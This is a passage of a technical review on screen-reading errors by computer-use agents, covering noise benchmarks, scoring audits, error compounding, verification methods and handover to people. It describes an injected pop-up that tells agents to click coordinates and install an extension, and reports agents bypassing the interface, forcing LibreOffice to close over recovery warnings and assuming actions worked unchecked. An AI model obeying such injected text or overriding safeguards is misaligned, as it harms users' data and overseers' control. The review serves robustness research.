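Smaller text had no significant effect in any of the 12 comparisons. The change was mild, since the program reduced font sizes by only a fifth and never made text smaller than 11 pixels. Capital letters in an 11-pixel font are about 8 pixels tall, and the strongest models in Vohra and Xu's experiment began to fail only at smaller heights. The result therefore doesn't contradict the evidence that very small text causes misreadings.

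The averages also hide a lot of instability. Across all 12 comparisons, smaller text turned 267 correct answers into wrong ones and 233 wrong answers into correct ones. Wang and colleagues used McNemar's test, which ignores the answers that stayed the same and compares the number that got worse, *b*, with the number that got better, *c*:

χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*)

For the pooled totals, this gives 33²/500 ≈ 2.2, below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5 percent level. Pooling counts the same 390 items repeatedly, which makes a false positive more likely, yet the difference is still not significant. But about one answer in nine changed, so a new font size could break a working routine for someone who relies on an agent to press a particular button every day, even if average accuracy stays the same.

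Instructions that identified the target by its relative position caused by far the largest losses, from 27.1 points for GTA1 to 56.0 for UI-TARS. The target was just as visible as before, so the models failed to work out which element the instruction meant. Some errors came from matching words in the instruction to text on the screen. For example, one model clicked the label "First Name" instead of the field below it.

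An element list could help here because it contains the position of every box. In the settings window, the text field ends at pixel 420. Ordinary code can find the control to its right by searching the same row for the first box that starts after that point, which is the gear at pixel 436. Wang and colleagues generated their instructions in much the same way, using a program that found the nearest control and calculated its direction. Replacing text extraction with pixels removes OCR and captioning errors, but it also removes these exact positions, so the model has to estimate them from the image.

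Much larger models find elements far more accurately, as their ScreenSpot-Pro scores show, and they may handle relative positions well. The result matters most to developers who want a small, cheap model that can run on their own computers.

### Pop-ups, shrunken screenshots and extra windows

*OSWorld* (2024) tested GPT-4V agents on screenshots with numbered boxes and found that the agents were not robust to changes in layout or to clutter on the screen. Higher screenshot resolution usually helped.

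*AgentHijack* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applied nine kinds of disruption to OSWorld's 369 tasks. The agents received only screenshots. Five of the disruptions changed what was visible, and the table gives success rates for three of the models.

| Screen | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | UI-TARS-72B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 24.2% | 22.4% | 8.1% |
| 50 red stars | 23.3% | 20.4% | 6.6% |
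| Subtitle across the bottom | 22.8% | 19.3% | 6.3% |
| Second application open | 19.3% | 18.9% | 2.8% |
| Screenshot at half size | 11.7% | 14.3% | 7.0% |
| Large pop-up | 10.3% | 15.5% | 5.2% |

Decorations such as stars and subtitles did little harm to UI-TARS-1.5-7B, but halving the screenshot's width and height to 960 × 540 pixels cut its success rate by more than half. That resizing shrinks a 10-pixel-tall capital letter to 5 pixels. Some of the drop may also come from errors in converting coordinates.

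A second application hurt Gemini 2.5 Pro most, cutting the number of tasks it completed from about 30 to about 10. Sun and colleagues describe agents acting in the wrong window.

The pop-up is harder to interpret as ordinary noise. By default it covers a quarter of the screen and contains an instruction to click at particular coordinates to install an extension. An agent that obeys has read the screen correctly but followed the wrong instruction. Another of the nine disruptions locks the screen and requires a password that the agent doesn't have. A person without the password would fail too, so this tests whether an agent can recognise an impossible situation rather than cope with noise.

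Sun and colleagues report an average of 18.7 percent for UI-TARS-1.5-7B, but that includes the clean run. The average for the nine disruptions alone is 18.1 percent, a relative drop of about 25 percent from the clean run.

They then trained this model on disrupted screens, rewarding it when it completed a task. They also added a second copy of the model to describe screen changes and check for problems before the task began. Success with pop-ups rose from 10.3 to 21.5 percent, but with half-size screenshots it rose only from 11.7 to 12.5 percent. Training can teach an agent to ignore a pop-up, but it can't restore detail missing from the screenshot. Even the larger gain may be overstated, because the 128 training tasks came from the same benchmark used for testing.

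Wang and colleagues had less success with training. They trained only a tiny part of UI-TARS-1.5-7B on up to 25,000 examples, including altered pages. The model's accuracy on zoomed pages with named targets fell from 85.3 to 77.2 percent. Training on real examples from other datasets also made the model worse, so they blame the training method more than the altered pages. A developer who trains an agent on noisy screens should check that it hasn't become worse on clean ones.

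### From a test to everyday use

Benchmarks give each type of noise a share of the tasks that suits the researchers, while real users meet some types every day and others almost never. If a fraction *q* of an agent's tasks involve noise, its overall success rate is

(1 − *q*) × *p*₍clean₎ + *q* × *p*₍noisy₎

For Self-Operating Computer, if 20 percent of tasks have noise, this gives 0.8 × 85.6 + 0.2 × 71.4 ≈ 82.8 percent. If every task has noise, the result is 71.4 percent. A company can estimate *q* from a sample of its own screens, and should test the types of noise it finds there.

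Short tasks are another limitation. RealGUINoise stops after ten steps, but people take a median of about 1.6 hours on the tasks in OSWorld 2.0. Noise has more opportunities to interfere in a longer task, but the agent also has more time to notice and recover, so we can't estimate the loss on a long task by multiplying the loss on a short one.

The tested models are also out of date. AgentHijack's best agent completed about a quarter of the clean tasks, far below current models' Ubuntu scores in OS-Omni. OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, so even the RealGUINoise figures probably overstate the losses of the best current agents. Developers can still use the paired method on a new model, but they have to run the test again.

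### When the scoring is wrong

Automatic scoring can mark a correct result as a failure. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, July 2026) checked 150 public runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures and found 15.3 percent of the verdicts wrong, with a 95 percent interval of 10.4 to 22.0. In 16 runs the agent had done the task but the scoring program rejected the result. In another seven the task was impossible. For example, one OSWorld task asked for the battery percentage of a virtual machine with no battery data.

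| Benchmark | Failures checked | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 21.7% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0% |

These verdicts involve some judgement. Of the 104 runs that two human groups and two language models all reviewed, the share marked wrong ranged from 7.7 to 20.2 percent, depending on the reviewer.

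Dong and colleagues checked only failures, so their audit can't show how often benchmarks accept bad work. In an audit reported in *Veritas* (2026), the scoring program accepted a wrong result or rejected a correct one in 27 of the 82 tasks checked from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work. Across all the benchmarks in that audit, scoring was more often too lenient than too strict.

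The two kinds of scoring error affect a paired test differently. Suppose an agent's true success rate falls from 80 percent on clean screens to 60 percent on noisy ones, a relative degradation of 25 percent. If the scoring program rejects 10 percent of correct results, the measured rates are 72 and 54 percent, and the relative degradation is still 25 percent. If it instead accepts 10 percent of failures, the measured rates are 82 and 64 percent, and the relative degradation appears to be only 22 percent.

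This calculation assumes that the program makes mistakes equally often on clean and noisy screens. But noise sends agents along unusual routes, and a program that recognises only the expected solution may wrongly reject more of those runs, which would exaggerate the effect of noise. RealGUINoise partly avoids this by having its judge look at the whole run, but the judge's rules are lenient because an agent passes if it performed the correct action at any point, even if it became confused afterwards.

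Wrong verdicts also make it harder to attribute failures to screen reading. Of the 122 genuine failures in the audit, Dong and colleagues traced only nine to choosing the wrong control or coordinates. The most common cause, with 36 cases, was repeating an action that had no effect. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page continued to show "No Results". Failing to notice an unchanged screen may itself involve a reading error, so misreading probably contributed to more than nine failures.

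Developers should save a screenshot from every step of a test, even if the agent receives only text. When Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots from the records, their two language-model judges changed 12 and 13 verdicts. One judge detected 8 wrongly rejected results instead of 14, and the other detected 6 instead of 10.

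## Catching a misreading before it causes harm

A misread word often causes harm several steps later. Suppose an agent has to change the email address for a customer called Hartmann, but it misreads "Hartman" in the customer list as "Hartmann" and opens the wrong customer's page. That page has the same address field, Save button and confirmation message as the right one, so the agent can read every later screen correctly and still send Hartman's reports to Hartmann.

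Retrying the last step wouldn't help, because the Save button worked as it should. *SHIELDA* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviews 55 studies of failures in AI agents and lists misclicks, text-recognition errors and error propagation as separate types. A better parser makes the first misreading less likely, but once one happens, only a later check can stop it from spreading.

### How errors add up over a task

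Let *q* be the probability that an agent reads the screen correctly at each step. If errors are independent, and any error the agent doesn't repair ruins the task, the chance of getting through *n* steps without repairs is *q*ⁿ. At 99 percent per step, this gives

0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74 and 0.99³¹⁸ ≈ 0.04

A task in the original OSWorld benchmark typically takes 30 steps, while one model averaged 318 on its successor, OSWorld 2.0. If the agent notices and repairs half of its misreadings, the rate of harmful errors falls from 1 to 0.5 percent per step, which makes a large difference on long tasks.

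| Misreadings repaired | 30 steps succeed | 318 steps succeed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 4% |
| Half | 86% | 20% |
| Nine in ten | 97% | 73% |

Real agents can do better than the simple formula because many misreadings are harmless and many wrong clicks are easy to undo. After its first stage of training, the phone agent UIAnchor exactly matched the reference action only 66.28 percent of the time, according to Zhou and colleagues. At that rate, the formula gives an 8 percent chance of completing even a six-step task. Yet the agent completed 49.1 percent of the tasks in AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks. Part of the difference arises because the exact-match measure counts valid alternative actions as mistakes.

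The best agents leave few errors unrepaired, at least on short tasks. 赵 (2026), in *中国智能体登顶OSWorld 90.2%成功率拿下双项冠军*, reported that an agent from a company in Zhejiang completed 90.2 percent of the original OSWorld tasks. Under the formula, that success rate implies that unrepaired errors of all kinds occur in only about 0.3 percent of steps.

Agents can also do worse than the formula predicts, because one mistake makes others more likely. On the wrong page, an agent may look for a control that isn't there and press a similar one. If it copies a wrong name into its notes, it will trust that name even on screens that clearly show the right one.

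### Long tasks in OSWorld 2.0

*OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) tested agents on 108 tasks, such as filing an expense claim using receipts from email and a bank account. The agents worked from screenshots, with a limit of 500 steps. The benchmark gives partial credit for the checkpoints an agent passes, with about 27 per task on average, and separately records whether the agent completed the whole task.

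Some agents could perform several actions before receiving another screenshot. The table calls this "batched".

| Agent | Actions per task | Steps per task | Partial score | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, batched | 481.8 | 103 | 54.8% | 20.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, one action at a time | 190.5 | 190.5 | 49.3% | 18.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, batched | 597.1 | 160.7 | 48.9% | 18.2% |
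| Claude Opus 4.7, one action at a time | 318.4 | 318.4 | 49.1% | 13.9% |
| GPT-5.5, batched | 149.8 | 95.2 | 49.5% | 13.0% |

Both Claude models completed slightly more tasks with batching (only about two and five more), even though the agent acts without seeing the result of each action. Taking screenshots more often doesn't help much if the agent doesn't use them to check its work.

Completion rates fell sharply as tasks got longer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24 percent of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, but none of the models in that comparison completed any task longer than 163 minutes. Either accumulated errors or forgotten instructions could explain this pattern, since longer tasks also have more requirements.

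XLANG Lab attributes most failures to lost requirements, missed updates and skipped checks, rather than to trouble operating the interface. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* also reports more planning and verification failures than wrong clicks in its audit. We therefore can't work out how accurately Claude Opus 4.7 reads screens from its 13.9 percent and the formula's 4 percent.

Some failures began with an out-of-date view of the screen. On a travel site, a pop-up kept moving, and although the agent located the close button correctly in its screenshot, the button had moved by the time the agent clicked. In another task, a chat message changed the purchasing rules while the agent was working on an earlier request, and the agent continued under the old rules.

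Recovery and repair together took up less than 7 percent of each model's activity. Spending more time on repairs would probably help, but only if the agent first noticed that something was wrong.

Newer agents score higher, but the numbers are hard to compare. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark*, reported 73 percent for Simular's agent Sai and 62.57 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If these are partial scores, they should be compared with Claude Opus 4.8's 54.8 percent, not its 20.6 percent. Agents can also have different tools. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) lets its agent run commands as well as operate the screen, and a command that reads a file directly avoids screen-reading errors.

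Claude Opus 5 scores 83.4 percent on the original OSWorld and 75.7 percent on *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a benchmark whose tasks average 9.2 subgoals that depend on one another. The strongest models may now lose much less than before on tasks with several dependent parts.

### When a check is worth its cost

Checking every reading would make an agent slow and expensive. Let *p* be the probability that a reading is wrong, *L* the loss if the agent acts on it, and *c* the cost of a check. The agent should act without checking only if

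*p* × *L* < *c*

A run of Claude Opus 4.7 on OSWorld 2.0, taking one action at a time, cost about $35.80, or 11 cents per step. If a check costs as much as one step and 1 percent of readings are wrong, checking breaks even when a misreading would cost $0.11/0.01 = $11. The losses in this table are invented for illustration.

| Action | Loss if wrong | Expected loss | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a menu | $0.22, for two extra steps | $0.002 | Act |
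| Send a report to a customer | $50 | $0.50 | Check |
| Pay an invoice | $2,000 | $20 | Check |

No check catches every error. A check that catches a share *d* of errors is worth doing when *p* × *d* × *L* > *c*. With *d* = 0.8, the break-even loss rises to $13.75, and 0.2 percent of readings remain wrong after the check. The invoice still has an expected loss of $4, so it is worth having a person review it if the review costs $1. The report's remaining expected loss is 10 cents, so it can go out without a review.

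In the example of the customer Hartmann, the rule works only if *p* includes the earlier steps. The agent may be almost certain that it has found the Save button, but the result also depends on the name at the top of the page and the address in the field. The agent should therefore re-read both before pressing Save, even if each earlier click seemed too trivial to check.

### Confidence scores

To apply the rule, a developer needs an estimate of *p*. A confidence score can supply one if it is calibrated, meaning that readings with a score of 90 percent are right 90 percent of the time. A common way to measure calibration is to sort readings into groups by score, find the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and average the gaps:

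calibration error = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *N*) × |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|

where *n*ᵦ is the number of readings in group *b* and *N* is the total.

Suppose software reads 1,000 account numbers. It gives 800 of them a confidence of 99 percent, and 776 of those are right. It gives the other 200 a confidence of 80 percent, and 120 are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 2 and 20 percentage points, so the calibration error, their weighted average, is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 20 = 5.6 points. The smaller gap may do more harm, because the software reports a 1 percent chance of error for the first group when the true rate is 3 percent. A rule that relies on the reported confidence therefore underestimates the expected loss on these readings by a factor of three.

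A model that answers with coordinates has no obvious equivalent of this score. It assigns a probability to each number it writes, but 640 and 641 may hit the same button, so the probability of the exact answer can be low even when the model is almost certain to hit the target.

A model may also give coordinates for a target that doesn't exist. *Zoom to Essence* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared models on OSWorld-G, a grounding benchmark that includes instructions for elements that aren't on the screen. The right response is to decline, but UI-TARS-7B, UGround-7B and OpenAI's Operator never did. Gemini 2.5 Pro declined in 38.9 percent of such cases. These are older models, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model has found the target whenever it gives coordinates.

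The same paper offers indirect evidence that a model's probabilities partly indicate whether it is right. In its method, ZoomUI, a model first turns an instruction such as "take a screenshot" into a visual description such as "a gray camera icon". ZoomUI then adjusts extra numerical inputs until the model gives its own description a higher probability. On the ScreenSpot-Pro benchmark, this adjustment raised a seven-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 46.5 to 52.2 percent, but a three-billion-parameter model gained only 0.3 percentage points.

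That experiment didn't measure calibration. Before building a grounding model's confidence into the rule, a developer should compare it with the model's hit rate on a sample of labelled screens, and repeat the comparison when the software or the model changes.

### Zooming in and reading again

If a reading is doubtful, the easiest remedy is often to enlarge part of the screenshot and read it again. Li and colleagues tested several ways of doing this with OS-Atlas-7B, which found 18.9 percent of the ScreenSpot-Pro targets without any of them.

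The simplest method, ReGround, prompts the model for a first guess, crops an area around it, and prompts the model again. This raised accuracy to 40.2 percent. Accuracy was highest with a crop 1,024 pixels square and fell to 25.1 percent at 512. A small crop gives the model less context and is more likely to leave out the target.

ReGround can't recover from a first guess that is far off. For the instruction "delete file or folder", the model first chose a tab in a code editor behind the file window. The method then enlarged the wrong part of the screen, the area around that tab.

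ScreenSeekeR, the search method mentioned in the discussion of icons, avoids relying on one guess. Besides likely areas, GPT-4o suggests nearby elements, such as a "New" button that might be next to "Delete". OS-Atlas-7B then looks for these clues, and each possible area gets a higher score when the clues lie near its centre:

*s* = exp(−[(*x*′ − 0.5)² + (*y*′ − 0.5)²] / (2 × 0.3²))

Here *x*′ and *y*′ are a clue's coordinates within the area, each running from 0 to 1. A clue at the centre scores 1, one at the midpoint of an edge scores about 0.25, and one outside the area scores 0. The system searches the highest-scoring area first and can divide it further. GPT-4o checks the final box and can send the search elsewhere.

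ScreenSeekeR reached 48.1 percent, but ReGround achieved nearly three-quarters of the same improvement with one extra look. A developer might therefore start with ReGround and use ScreenSeekeR's full search only when the enlarged crop doesn't contain the target.

ZoomUI, from March 2026, decides where to zoom using the model's attention, the internal weights that indicate which parts of the input influence an answer. While the model is producing coordinates, the software crops and enlarges the area with the most attention, for up to three rounds. ZoomUI raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro from 26.8 to 52.8 percent without further training.

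Most of the gain came from zooming. Without it, accuracy was 20.4 percent, lower than the original model's. Across all types of software combined, zooming raised accuracy from about 29 to 66 percent on text and from 6 to 30 percent on icons. The visual descriptions didn't help with icons at all, although they are supposed to describe what an icon looks like. ZoomUI also needs access to the model's internal workings, so developers can't use it with a model they reach only through a company's online service.

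An agent can also learn when to zoom. In *GUI-Eyes*, Chen, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter model to choose between answering immediately and looking at a crop first. The training rewarded it for hitting the target and for choosing a crop that was close to the target and covered it. With 3,000 examples, its accuracy on the same benchmark rose from 16.1 to 44.8 percent. The gain includes the benefit of the training, so it doesn't isolate the effect of zooming.

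The strongest models of late 2026 find around nine in ten of these targets without tools, so they have less to gain from them. Even for these models, a crop should come from the original screenshot, because enlarging a shrunken copy can't restore lost detail.

### Using a second source

The accessibility tree can provide a second reading that doesn't depend on the pixels, as the discussion of combining sources explained.

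Some data contains its own check. International bank account numbers (IBANs) and payment card numbers include check digits, which ordinary code can compare with the rest of the number. This takes very little computation and detects any single wrong digit. Similarly, the lines of an invoice should add up to its total. These checks work however poor the screenshot is, but they can't detect that the agent has copied a valid account number from the wrong row.

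### How UIAnchor checks each action

UIAnchor combines a more thorough parser with checks before and after every action. Zhou and colleagues designed it after examining how two small open models, Qwen3-VL-4B and GUI-Owl-7B, failed on phone tasks.

| Type of failure | Share |
|---|---|
| Element | 31.5% |
| Click | 16.7% |
| Action | 11.1% |
| Planning | 27.8% |
| App | 7.4% |
| Too many steps | 5.6% |

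The first three types make up the 59.3 percent mentioned in the first section. The researchers collected about 3,100 recorded runs, but all six percentages are multiples of 1/54, so the breakdown may rest on as few as 54 failures. If so, the 95 percent interval for the combined share runs from about 46 to 72 percent.

The parser first divides the screenshot into regions using SAM2, a general model that finds the outlines of objects, and uses OCR to find the text. It relies on outlines because buttons and icons usually have clear edges, even in an unfamiliar app. It then looks for text within 60 pixels of each icon and, if that text is informative, uses it as the icon's name. Otherwise, it gives a captioning model the icon with some of its surroundings, which addresses one of OmniParser's main weaknesses.

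On ScreenSpot-v2, this parser found 90.6 percent of elements, compared with 87.9 percent for OmniParser 2. It did better on phone icons (91.5 versus 85.3 percent) but worse on desktop icons (85.7 versus 92.1 percent). Outlines therefore seem to suit phones, the system's main use, but not necessarily desktop programs.

**Before the action.** A controller calculates a score for the planned target:

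*C* = 0.6 × *S* + 0.4 × *F*

*S* measures how closely the plan's description of the target matches the element's text. *F*, from 0 to 1, measures whether the action looks possible, for example whether the right app is open and no dialog is in the way. If *C* is at least 0.7, the agent acts. If it is 0.3 or lower, the agent makes a new plan. For values in between, the agent acts but records the doubt.

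This safeguard is weaker than it sounds. When nothing blocks the screen, *F* is 1 and adds 0.4 to the score. Even a target with no similarity to the plan then scores above 0.3, so the agent clicks it. The check also can't catch a wrong label that matches the plan, such as "archive" for the bin icon in the earlier example. A stronger check would send the original crop to a different model and ask what the icon does.

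After an action, the controller compares the new screen with the previous one, and a vision-language model chooses one of four outcomes: the subtask is complete, the action worked but the subtask isn't finished, the agent has reached a wrong page, or nothing changed. In the last two cases, the agent can go back, choose another action, reopen the app, or avoid the action that failed.

An action can succeed and leave the screen unchanged. When a phone adds a song to a playlist, it may show a brief message and then return to the same screen. An agent that sees only the screenshots before and after may add the song again. If it made the same mistake with a payment, it would pay twice. UIAnchor captures these brief messages from Android through LSPosed. Most apps couldn't do the same, because LSPosed normally requires a modified phone.

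On AndroidWorld's 116 tasks, adding the parser raised the success rate from 59.5 to 62.9 percent, and adding the controller raised it to 67.2. These gains amount to about four and five tasks, and the standard error of each difference is about six points if we treat the runs as independent. The controller helped more on 37 tasks in unfamiliar apps, where it raised the success rate from 50.4 to 61.1 percent. The rate for editing tasks doubled from 28.6 to 57.1 percent.

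On AndroidWorld, the final training stage, reinforcement learning, improved results more than either the parser or the controller. This stage rewards an agent for successful attempts, and it raised the success rate from 51.8 to 67.2 percent with both components already in place.

Zhou and colleagues also grouped tasks by difficulty. UIAnchor completed 51.9 percent of 27 tasks that involved 20 to 30 steps, several apps and small targets, compared with 35.2 percent for Mobile-Agent-v3 and 20.4 percent for GPT-4o. It completed only 3.8 percent of 13 similar tasks with at least 30 steps. The checks helped on moderately long tasks, but the agent still almost always failed on the longest ones.

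UIAnchor took 2.7 seconds per step with the models running on a server. That is slow for a tap that is easy to undo, but the delay hardly matters before a payment.

### Handing over to a person

An agent should ask a person when the expected loss is still too high after checks that take less effort, or when the screen doesn't contain the answer. To do this, it must recognise that it needs help. *OSWorld 2.0* includes a simulated user who can supply missing information. In a visa-related task, weaker agents submitted incomplete applications instead of asking for the missing financial evidence.

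Agents sometimes looked for a way around an obstacle. Researchers found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 agents bypassed the visible interface in about 33 percent of 216 runs. One agent repeatedly forced LibreOffice to close and ignored its document-recovery warnings. In the RealGUINoise tests, unsafe behaviour was also more common on noisy screens. Developers therefore shouldn't leave the decision about whether to proceed entirely to the agent, and can make software require approval for payments, deletions and messages to customers.

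The approval request should include a clear crop of the original screen. If it contains only text from the element list, the reviewer sees the agent's misreading, "Hartmann", and can't tell that the screen shows "Hartman". Requests should also be rare enough for people to read them carefully, since someone who approves hundreds of correct actions a day is likely to miss an incorrect one.

### Practice outside benchmarks

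Robotic process automation (RPA) software, which repeats fixed steps in business programs, had similar problems long before language models. On a local computer, RPA software can usually identify a button through the application's own data. A remote desktop supplies only an image, so developers had to rely on OCR and image matching, and a new resolution or theme could break a working script.

Developers who wrote older automation scripts learned to keep the display settings fixed, wait for an expected word or image before each click, and use keyboard shortcuts where possible. Where they could, they installed software on the remote machine to read its controls directly. These methods still work for computer-use agents. But an older script generally stopped when it couldn't find its target, while an agent may choose something similar and continue.

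When Anthropic released its computer-use tool in 2024, the company warned in the documentation that Claude sometimes proceeded as if an action had worked without checking. It suggested telling the model to take a screenshot after each step and evaluate the result before moving on. It also advised having a person confirm actions with real consequences, such as financial transactions. OpenAI likewise recommended keeping a person involved when its own tool was used for high-stakes tasks.

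It is hard to find a well-documented public case in which a misread screen caused serious harm. *SHIELDA*'s failure types come from research papers rather than from a register of accidents, and the forced closures of LibreOffice happened in a test. The lack of public cases is only weak evidence that such harm is rare, because companies have little reason to publish their mistakes and may not know the cause. A payment to the wrong account looks the same in the bank's records whether the agent misread the number or the invoice was wrong. Without a screenshot from the moment the agent read the number, it may be impossible to tell which happened.
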